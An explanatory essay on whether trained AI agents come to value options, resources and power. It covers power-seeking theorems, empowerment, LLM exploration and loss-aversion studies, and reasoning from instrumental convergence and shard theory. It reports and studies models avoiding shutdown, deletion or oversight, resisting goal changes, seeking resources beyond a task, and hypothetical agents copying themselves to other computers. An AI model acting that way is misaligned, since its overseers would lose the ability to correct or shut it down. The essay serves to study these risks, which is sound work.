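The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something different. Agents lived for 10,000 steps:

| What the agent got rewards for | Average number of worms eaten |
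|---|---|
| Only eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and doing something different | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms usually starved beside the place where it had found one. Its records showed that worms sometimes appeared there, but the next worm was always somewhere else and stayed there until the agent ate it. The reward for variety made agents leave and search the other corridors.

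An agent that understood its world perfectly would not need this help, since it could work out where to look. Singh and colleagues argue that a major purpose of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limits, such as a short life or poor information. They cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best by simply maximising its number of descendants, but that an agent without that understanding does better if it also values things like food and sex.

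On this view, whether something is a means or an end depends on whether one looks at the agent or at the process that shaped it. Food is only a means to having descendants, but a hungry animal doesn't want it for that reason. The same could be true of choosing. Mistry and Liljeholm suggest that control may have gained value of its own because an animal's needs keep changing. After eating, it may want water, and a few hours later it will want food again. An inherited liking for alternatives could also have helped animals survive the loss of a food source.

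The simulations show only that this is possible. None of the reward functions included a reward for the number of available options, so the researchers did not test whether a liking for choice would help. Natural selection also doesn't search thousands of reward functions and keep the best. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a more realistic method, in which agents pass on slightly altered reward functions to their offspring and die of hunger or old age.

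An inherited liking for choice should not fade within an animal's life just because choosing has stopped bringing other rewards. Singh and colleagues point to this kind of evidence for curiosity. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that it gets them food, and the chance to explore stays rewarding without further pairing with food. The steady preference of Munuera's players fits an inherited liking for choice, but adults have had decades to learn that choosing is useful. Testing very young children or animals would do more to separate the two explanations than longer sessions with adults. Inherited rewards might also change with experience, as Bailey proposes for simulated agents in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*.

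A built-in reward for a useful activity can also be too strong. In the world with two boxes, some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more often than the best function did. Those agents ate less because they didn't stop to eat after opening a box.

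## Whether trained artificial agents keep options open

An artificial agent may head for places with more options even if it isn't rewarded for having them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that in certain environments, this is optimal for most reward functions.

### A fork with three outcomes

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to A, where the agent stays permanently. The right path leads to a room from which it can settle permanently in either B or C. The reward for each outcome is known to the agent, which maximizes only its long-run average reward, so rewards collected on the way don't matter.

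Take any three different rewards, such as 9, 5 and 1, and assign them to the outcomes in every possible order:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 | Left |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | Right |

The right path is better in four of the six cases, and the same is true for any three different numbers. The general theorem extends this result to larger environments. If one path leads to a copy of every final outcome on another path, plus at least one more that could be the best, then the first path is optimal for more assignments of the rewards than the second.

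Shutdown resembles A because an agent that lets someone switch it off ends in a single state it can't leave. An optimal agent therefore tends to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score.

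They measure the power of a state by the best reward the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, A has a power of 1/2. The room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Kreps's formula for the value of a menu has the same form, but his diner doesn't yet know what she will want, whereas this agent knows its rewards and only an outside observer is unsure of them.

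An agent that gets the most reward at C goes right because C is there. It then has no use for B, so if the door to B began to shrink, it would let the door vanish. Turner and colleagues also describe an agent that can go to a place with access to three outcomes or to one with access to only two of them. The first place has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but with random rewards, going there is optimal only a third of the time, because the best outcome is usually one of the two and the agent should take the direct route to it. The theorem therefore describes a tendency across many possible goals, and unlike Shin and Ariely's players, an agent that follows it need not give up anything to keep spare options.

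### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem assumes that the agent can see its whole situation and has found the best policy, which trained agents rarely do. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. The claim about "most" assignments of rewards also counts every assignment equally, although designers choose rewards on purpose. The result also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no general reason to go right, since the first step left is as likely to bring a high reward as the first step right.

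*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. In one example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule maximises nothing, but it still picks B for five of the six numbers. This tendency depends on the number being able to redirect the rule from A to B, so a rule that always picks A doesn't have it. The result covers many more systems than the original theorem, but applying it to a particular trained system still requires showing that the system can be redirected in this way.

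Training narrows down what an agent might pursue, but many reward functions can fit the same training data and differ in situations that never came up. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that faces shutdown for the first time. If a reward function fits the training data and favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for some state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the data equally well. Under the new function, the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly by staying on. The reverse swap doesn't work equally well, because an agent can enter shutdown only once. The argument requires the agent to be patient enough to care about the repeated rewards and to have learned one of these reward functions.

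*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals but argues that this is often little help in predicting what an agent will do. For example, one path may lead to a workshop and another to a library, each giving the agent something the other doesn't. Without knowing the agent's goal, we can't tell which path offers more power in a sense that would make most agents prefer it. Predictions should be more reliable when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because few alternatives offer as much.

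### Agents that get a reward for having options

Designers can also make an agent value options directly. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure for this in 2005, which they called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's next n actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the later observation, and I is their mutual information, which is how many bits someone learns about S by being told A. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could mix its possible sequences of actions. If actions always have the same results, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. On a grid where the agent can stay still or move one square in four directions, its empowerment for a single step is

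in the open: log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits

in a corner: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

An agent rewarded for empowerment would therefore avoid corners and dead ends. It would also ignore buttons with purely random effects, because pressing them gives it no control over the result. Mistry and Liljeholm's instrumental divergence is the same quantity calculated with the two actions equally likely, and their green and blue slot machines give a player 0.7 bits by either measure.

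An agent rewarded for empowerment can easily miss other rewards. Suppose food in the corner gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step it stays there, and the designer adds a bonus for each bit of empowerment. The agent has 0.74 bits less empowerment in the corner than in the open. With a bonus of 1 per bit, it goes to the food, because it gains 1 and loses only 0.74. With a bonus of 2 per bit, it would lose about 1.5 to gain 1, so it stays in the open and doesn't eat.

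In a door game, this agent would save the door to a room known to be empty, because empowerment measures how many states the agent can reach, not how much they are worth. The more doors it had, the less losing one would matter. If each door leads to a different state, losing one of three doors lowers its empowerment by 0.58 bits, but losing one of nine lowers it by only 0.17. Some of Ainslie's pigeons acted to remove an option, but this agent never would, because an extra action can't lower its empowerment.

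Turner and colleagues point out that the choice of n is arbitrary and can change the result. In one of their examples, empowerment alternates between two values as n switches between odd and even. Empowerment also depends only on where the agent can end up. For example, suppose two cities each have two places for lunch and two for dinner. In the first city, each lunch place is within reach of only one dinner place, while in the second, both dinner places are within reach of either lunch place, so a visitor can always combine her favourites. Her empowerment is the same in both cities because she can reach two places at each meal in either one.

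Designers can also base the reward on someone else's empowerment. According to Turner and colleagues, agents that maximise a person's empowerment behave helpfully in simulations, and agents that minimise it become adversaries. In all these cases the agents care about options because designers wrote options into their reward, so the results can't show whether ordinary training would have the same effect.

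### Language models in a game of combinations

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and then from further training on tasks and ratings. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, tested how they explore in *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs work. The researchers gave four models 500 moves and compared them with records from 29,493 human players:

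| Player | Average number of elements found in 500 moves |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Pan and colleagues then examined why players chose particular elements. Players might favour elements they had seldom tried. The researchers scored uncertainty about an element as the square root of log T / (t + 1), where T is the number of moves so far and t is how often the player has used the element. Players might also favour elements with high empowerment, which in this study means elements that would open up many new combinations. In the game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one.

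GPT-4o and the two Llama models relied mostly on uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight. People used both, and o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. Telling GPT-4o to look for elements that open up possibilities raised its average to 43 elements, but the improvement was not significant. DeepSeek-R1, which like o1 reasons at length before it answers, found about as many elements as people.

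The researchers suggest that the weaker models decide too early. In Llama 3.1 70B, activity that tracked uncertainty was strongest in layer 2 and activity that tracked empowerment in layer 72, but the model's choice was already predictable from layer 1. This evidence is only suggestive. When the researchers switched off the part that tracked uncertainty, most of the model's moves became invalid, so this part probably did more than guide exploration.

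The high weight for o1 also doesn't show that it values options for their own sake. The aim of the game is to find as many elements as possible, so making an element that leads to 83 others is a good move, and o1's training data may also have included lists of recipes. Players never lose an element they have found, so the game doesn't test whether a model would give something up to keep one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may play very differently.

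In bandit tasks, which are closer to the door game, the common fault has been dropping options too soon. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes language models as often short-sighted, because they settle on an option that has rewarded them and explore too little. In *TextBandit* (2025), small models tended to keep choosing an option they had first picked at random. Qwen3-4B picked the best option 89.2 percent of the time, but the larger Qwen3-8B did so only 37.5 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 31.6 percent. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models of the same size from the same developer. A model that sticks with an early choice would let most doors in Shin and Ariely's game vanish, and might well earn more than their players did. This would not show good judgment, because the model would do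 the same if a better room were available.

### How much losses count

If people keep doors open because losses matter more to them than equal gains, then an agent that weighs losses and gains equally should keep fewer open. Researchers measure this difference with a loss-aversion coefficient. A coefficient of 2 means that a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, so a person would accept a coin flip that could lose her £5 only if it could also win her more than £10.

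Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured loss aversion in nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3. The models chose between a sure amount and an even gamble, with sums from £0.20 to £12. Their loss-aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2.25 in the classic estimate for people and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis. Ignoring other features of their choices, a model with a coefficient of 0.88 would accept an even chance of losing £5 or winning £4.40, while a model at 1.59 would accept the same risk only if it could win at least £7.95.

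Most of the models were still risk-averse, usually choosing a sure amount over a gamble worth the same on average. A model could therefore keep a safe alternative without being especially averse to losses.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how each gain or loss would feel. When the models rated one amount at a time, most rated gains as more intense than equal losses. That difference largely disappeared in their choices. Asking a model how much it would mind losing an option is therefore probably a poor way to find out what it would do.

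Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found little loss aversion in Qwen3-4B when it reasoned before answering. They also found a reversed endowment effect, so the model lacked the usual human reluctance to part with what one has. But when they prompted the model to be afraid, it turned down every gamble. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 earlier models for 30 human-like biases and found each bias in at least some of them.

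These coefficients support only a weak prediction about whether a model would save doors. They come from imaginary gambles over small sums, and Shin and Ariely did not show that ordinary loss aversion caused their players to save doors. A model could also save doors for another reason, such as training on a lot of advice to keep one's options open.

### The price of a refund

One study estimated how much models would pay for flexibility, although it wasn't designed to. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models book hotel rooms for a user they knew nothing about. Each of 240 decisions offered two rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features, including whether the user could cancel for a refund up to 24 hours ahead. From these decisions, the researchers estimated how much extra each model would pay for each feature.

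A refundable booking is an option in the plainest sense, and its value depends on how likely the guest is to cancel. Suppose a non-refundable room costs HK$2,400 and a refundable one costs x more. A guest who cares only about her average cost should pay the extra if her chance of cancelling is at least

x / (2,400 + x)

| Who chose | Extra paid for a refundable room | Chance of cancelling that would justify it |
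|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | HK$122 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$439 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | HK$712 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$1,616 | 40% |

The models may have given too little weight to money in general, since they also overpaid for access to the hotel's club. But relative to what people paid, all three overpaid most for the refund, and they paid less than people did for a harbour view. This is some evidence that these models will pay a lot to be able to cancel, at least on someone else's behalf and with someone else's money.

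The sizes are much less certain. The Llama figure is partly an extrapolation, because it exceeds HK$1,600, the largest possible price difference between two rooms in the experiment. Llama's price for club access also depended on wording, falling from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when Reusens and colleagues cut a description of what the club offered.

The user's profile mattered even more. For a student on a tight budget, the amount Llama would pay for a refund fell to HK$414 and GPT-4o's fell to HK$370, while Gemini always booked the cheapest room. When shown three earlier bookings in which the student had taken the cheaper room, Llama would pay HK$164 and GPT-4o HK$129, close to the HK$115 that human leisure travellers paid. A stable taste for flexibility should not disappear so easily, so the models seem to have estimated what the user would want, and estimated too high when they had no information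 about the user.

### Giving up points to avoid restrictions

Other experiments test whether models will give something up to protect their own abilities. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told eight models to score as many points as possible by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. Picking 3 also had a drawback, such as restrictions on the model's capabilities, less computing power, human oversight, shutdown or deletion, and the researchers varied its severity from 0 to 10. A model that picks 2 to avoid a restriction gives up one point to keep its options open.

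Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to making a consistent trade-off. It gave up a point more often as the restrictions on its capabilities became more severe, and at a severity of 5 it was about equally likely to give up the point or keep it. Claude Opus 4.1 took the full three points whatever the restriction, and gave one up only to avoid deletion. GPT-5 almost always accepted oversight. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, 26 showed no trade-off and only five showed a clear and consistent one.

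In a sixth scenario, the prompt offered the model free time to use as it pleased if it picked 2. This was the closest these experiments came to testing whether a model would give up points for a free choice. Five of the eight models showed no trade-off there either. But the points were worth nothing, and the models never received the free time. The prompt also presented each restriction as a drawback, so a model could avoid it simply because that seemed to be the expected answer.

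A model might also avoid restrictions to score more points later. Mikaelson and colleagues checked this by announcing that the current round was the last, a situation like the final clicks of a door game, when a saved door has little use. The models' responses did not fit a simple plan to protect future points. However, this check was less precise than the main experiment because it had only ten answers per level of severity.

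Tests in realistic settings find little of this behaviour. Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put frontier models in charge of a simulated computer system and looked for attempts to gain resources, escape oversight or resist being switched off beyond what the task required. After they corrected for grading errors, the rate of such attempts was between 0 and about 5 percent for each model. The test could detect this behaviour, since it caught every case when the researchers told models to seek power. Models more often resisted changes to their goals, which an agent could do without any interest in extra options.

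### Experiments still to do

Language models have preferences about what they work on. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models choose between tasks they then had to perform, and the models avoided tedious ones. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a favourite subject about a quarter of the time when it cost them coins, although nobody knows what coins mean to a model. These preferences are for particular tasks and topics, and a model that likes philosophy might be just as content to be assigned it as to choose it.

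No published study appears to have given a language model a choice between picking its own task and having the same task assigned, or a bandit task with vanishing options. Both experiments would be cheap to run. An experimenter could give a model several software tools, let access to each one expire after a period without use, and charge a small part of the model's budget for each renewal. In a control condition, the tools would never expire. In another, one of the expiring tools would be useless for the job, and the model would be told so.

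The experimenter would have to disguise the task, because a current model's training data probably includes descriptions of the door game. If the model recognised the game, it might let the doors vanish because it had learned the experiment's results, or keep them from vanishing because it was imitating a human participant.

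## What human and animal behaviour implies for trained AI systems

Until someone runs these experiments, anyone who wants to predict whether AI systems will come to value options has to rely partly on people and animals. The argument from their behaviour has four steps:

1. Options, resources and influence are useful for most goals.
2. Training that rewards success will therefore often reward an AI system for getting and keeping them.
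3. In people and animals, a process that rewarded success seems to have produced a liking for options that persists when they no longer help.
4. Training might therefore produce AI systems that value options, resources or influence for themselves.

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued for the first step. Alex Turner, first author of the theorem about optimal policies, argues for the second and fourth. In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, written under the name TurnTrout, he reasons from how training works and doesn't rely on the pigeon experiments. The third step rests on the experiments with humans and animals.

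### Things that help with almost any goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract this. Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from his own website, explains that such a robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist being unplugged, because it can't play chess while it is off (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

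Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals make an agent more likely to achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

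Something useful may still not be worth the resources it takes. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An agent that no longer needs an ability can also do better without it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a program built to search through chess moves will not start looking outside them. This is a good objection for ordinary chess programs, which can't get money even if it would help them, but a weaker one for an agent that can browse the web, run other programs and spend its user's money.

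The first step is also more convincing for money or computing power than for any particular option, because money can buy chess books or paperclips, while a shrinking red door leads only to the red room.

### What training would reward

TurnTrout expects people to train AI agents to complete tasks reliably. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money or access to computers, so training will repeatedly reinforce the behaviour that gains it. He thinks there is a decent chance that the agent will then seek power for its own sake as well as for the user.

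A simple example shows when training would encourage waste. Suppose an agent can reserve a backup server before each task for 1 point. Its main server fails in one task out of five, and the backup then earns it 10 points that it would otherwise have lost. Compared with never reserving a backup, always reserving one gains

0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point per task

If the agent can tell beforehand which tasks are at risk, it does better by reserving a backup only for those:

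0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8 points per task

Training therefore favours the selective agent by 0.8 points per task. But if reservations are free, both agents gain 2 points, so a score that counts only results is the same for both. Training penalises useless backups only if designers charge for them, for example by limiting how much the agent can spend.

Many training tasks never make options scarce. A language model that answers a geography question doesn't lose access to anything while it writes, so rewarding it for correct answers can't reward it for keeping options open. Training on millions of such questions would provide little support for the second step and wouldn't show how the model behaves once options can expire.

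Even when options are scarce, we can't tell from an agent's success in training why it keeps them. TurnTrout notes that an agent that wants power for itself and one that wants it only to finish the assigned task may take the same actions, so rewarding those actions could strengthen either motive. He is interested in basing rewards on activity inside the model instead, but gives no method.

He compares the problem with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. He hypothesises that human raters approved of answers that echoed their beliefs, so training reinforced the echoing. The comparison makes it more plausible that a trained behaviour can spread beyond what designers wanted. But a chatbot may still flatter users as a means to approval, so the comparison doesn't show that flattery has become an end in itself.

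### How far the animals resemble the machines

The human and animal evidence is more about having options than about having influence over others. Pigeons preferred having a second disc to choose from, and people gave up points to pick a picture themselves, but Ferreira and colleagues found no significant willingness to pay for power over another person. So even if a taste for choosing were firmly established, it would give little reason to expect a taste for controlling others.

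Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reports that critics have called Omohundro's argument anthropomorphic or said it applies only to evolved systems. This objection fails against his chess robot example, because money buys chess books whether or not the buyer evolved. It is much stronger against inferring from pigeons that a robot would come to value money for its own sake. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge researchers who point out that trained agents need not have human-like instincts for power.

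Natural selection and AI training correct waste in different ways. If a pigeon wastes a few pecks on a second disc, selection works against the habit only to the extent that it leaves the pigeon with fewer descendants. A rough inherited liking for choice can therefore survive for a long time if it is useful on the whole. Gradient training changes the model itself. After each batch of attempts, a program estimates how small changes to the model's internal numbers would affect the score, then adjusts those numbers to improve it. If making useless reservations lowers the score, training can weaken that behaviour without waiting for generations to pass.

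But this correction usually stops when training does. A person who learned to like choosing may slowly lose that preference once choosing stops bringing rewards. A deployed model with fixed weights can react to what it reads during a task, but its underlying tendencies stay the same until its developers train it again. A wasteful habit could therefore last longer in a model than in a person.

Supporters of shard theory think that human learning is still a good guide to AI training. In their terms, a "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it earned rewards. For example, a child who has often enjoyed juice may develop a shard that favours plans involving juice. *Shard Theory: An Overview* describes a research programme that relates the rewards a learner receives to the values it develops, in both people and trained models. AXRP (2023),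 a podcast interview with Quintin Pope, one of the theory's main developers, describes the focus as what AI training has in common with learning within a human lifetime.

*Shard Theory*, a 2022 series by Pope, Turner and colleagues, treats people as useful evidence because each of them has formed values by learning, and no other kind of learner is known to have formed human values. This is different from comparing AI training with evolution. One essay in the series argues that evolution is a bad analogy for advanced AI, and another argues that the genome can't specify human values and biases directly.

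Whether people learn or inherit their preference for choice affects how much it can tell us about AI. If they learn it because choosing is often rewarded, it is an example of the process that shard theorists expect in trained models. If they inherit it, it is more informative about natural selection. The steady preference of Munuera's players fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence in an argument about training.

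A language model could also copy the preference from human text, without either history. But that text also contains plenty of advice to commit and stop hoarding, so a copied preference might not be strong or consistent. It should show up most in familiar human situations, such as hotel bookings, and change when the model writes on behalf of a different sort of person. A preference that came from rewards during training should be strongest in the kinds of task that produced those rewards.

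### Whether a capable planner drops a useless means

On Bostrom's account, a capable agent has no reason to keep using a means that has stopped working. It routinely changes its subgoals as it learns, and it needn't seek knowledge or intelligence that wouldn't help it. People often value their own survival for its own sake, but he argues that an artificial agent could value survival only for what it lets the agent do. Omohundro adds that a system able to improve itself would want to remove its own irrationalities, if doing so didn't take too many resources.

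This is a strong argument about means, but it doesn't cover cases where training has already led an agent to value a means as an end. An agent that values spare servers for themselves isn't making a mistake by its own standards when it keeps one it will never use. Omohundro and Bostrom also argue that capable agents will usually protect their final goals from change. If they are right, greater intelligence would help an agent drop means that don't serve its goals, but it would also help the agent protect a useless goal it already has.

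A planner may also pay to keep options it doesn't need, because checking whether it needs them can cost more than keeping them. If renewing a server costs 1 cent and working out whether it will be needed costs 2 cents, always renewing is sensible. This would look like a liking for spare servers, but the planner should stop renewing automatically if the fee rises to 5 dollars.

The writer Gwern, replying to TurnTrout, doubts that the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental motives matters here. Gwern argues that an agent that faces all kinds of tasks should keep some savings or spare computing power even if it can't say what they are for, just as people buy insurance. Gwern adds that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act. A muscle fires when it receives a signal, and the movement serves a purpose even though the muscle doesn't deliberate.

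TurnTrout predicts that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they will seek power in unfamiliar situations without any larger plan. Gwern replies that a flexible agent with useful habits would do both, so these predictions can't distinguish the two motives. A test that distinguishes them has to make the habit useless and check whether the agent notices.

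### Two reasons to keep an option

The two motives are easiest to compare when the agent knows what the option is worth:

| What happens | If the option is only a means | If the agent values the option itself |
|---|---|---|
| The option becomes worthless | The agent stops paying for it | The agent goes on paying, up to some price |
| The task ends | The agent lets the option go, unless it expects more work or doubts that it has finished | The agent keeps the option if it can |
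| Someone asks for the option back | The agent agrees if it no longer needs the option, but may resist if it does | The agent is reluctant even when the option is useless |

The end of a task is less clear-cut than it sounds. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to count them again, as long as this cost it nothing. Suppose finishing the task is worth 100 points and the agent thinks there is a one in a million chance that it has miscounted. Another check is then worth at most

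100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 points

A fee of 0.01 points should end the checking. An agent that values the resources themselves might still pay it.

An agent that keeps options only as a means to a goal is not safer than one that values them for themselves. If the first agent needs a server to earn 100 points, it has reason to give up almost 100 points to stop someone from revoking its access. The second agent might give up only half a point to keep a spare server. But the first agent's reason disappears when the task ends, and designers can weaken it earlier by making it part of the agent's goal to obey requests to give up access. The second agent would still value the spare server after being shown that it was useless.

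The second motive could also cause trouble even if the agent has no larger plan. In one of TurnTrout's invented examples, an agent habitually buys slightly more computing power than it needs "just in case". In a more dangerous one, it copies itself to other computers and explains that this will help it serve the user. Wasting half a point in each of 10,000 tasks adds up to 5,000 points, even if no single purchase looks suspicious.

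### Training agents with and without scarce options

An experimenter could test the argument by training agents that differ only in their experience with options. She would start with copies of one language model and train them on the same office tasks. In every group, the main software tool would fail in one task out of five, and the agent would need a spare one:

| Group | Spare tools | Warning of a failure |
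|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Expire unless the agent pays 1 point | None |
| Permanent | Never expire | None |
| Warned | Expire unless the agent pays 1 point | Before each task |

She would train several copies in each group, because a single copy might have a quirk unrelated to the training. She would then stop adjusting them and offer them options they had never paid to keep, such as storage space or access to a database.

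The agent would first predict its score with and without each option. The main test would use only cases where the option was useless and the agent correctly predicted no difference. The experimenter would then raise the number of points deducted for keeping the option from 0 to 5, to find the deduction at which the agent gave it up half the time.

She would repeat the test after the last task, and again with a request to hand the option back. Both times she would also include an option the agent still needed, to check that it hadn't learned to give everything up.

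An agent might pay to keep an option out of habit, because paying had been the right response in training. An experimenter could test for this by changing the action that keeps the option, for instance from pressing the usual button to writing a short request. An agent that wrote the request would be doing more than repeating a rewarded action. Adding a second button that looked like the renewal button but did nothing would identify agents that press whatever is available.

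If every group paid equally for useless options, and so did the original model, the habit would most likely come from the text that model learned from. If only the scarce group paid, that would be good evidence that rewarding agents for keeping useful options can make them value useless ones. The warned group would show whether designers can prevent this by telling agents during training when a spare tool will be needed.
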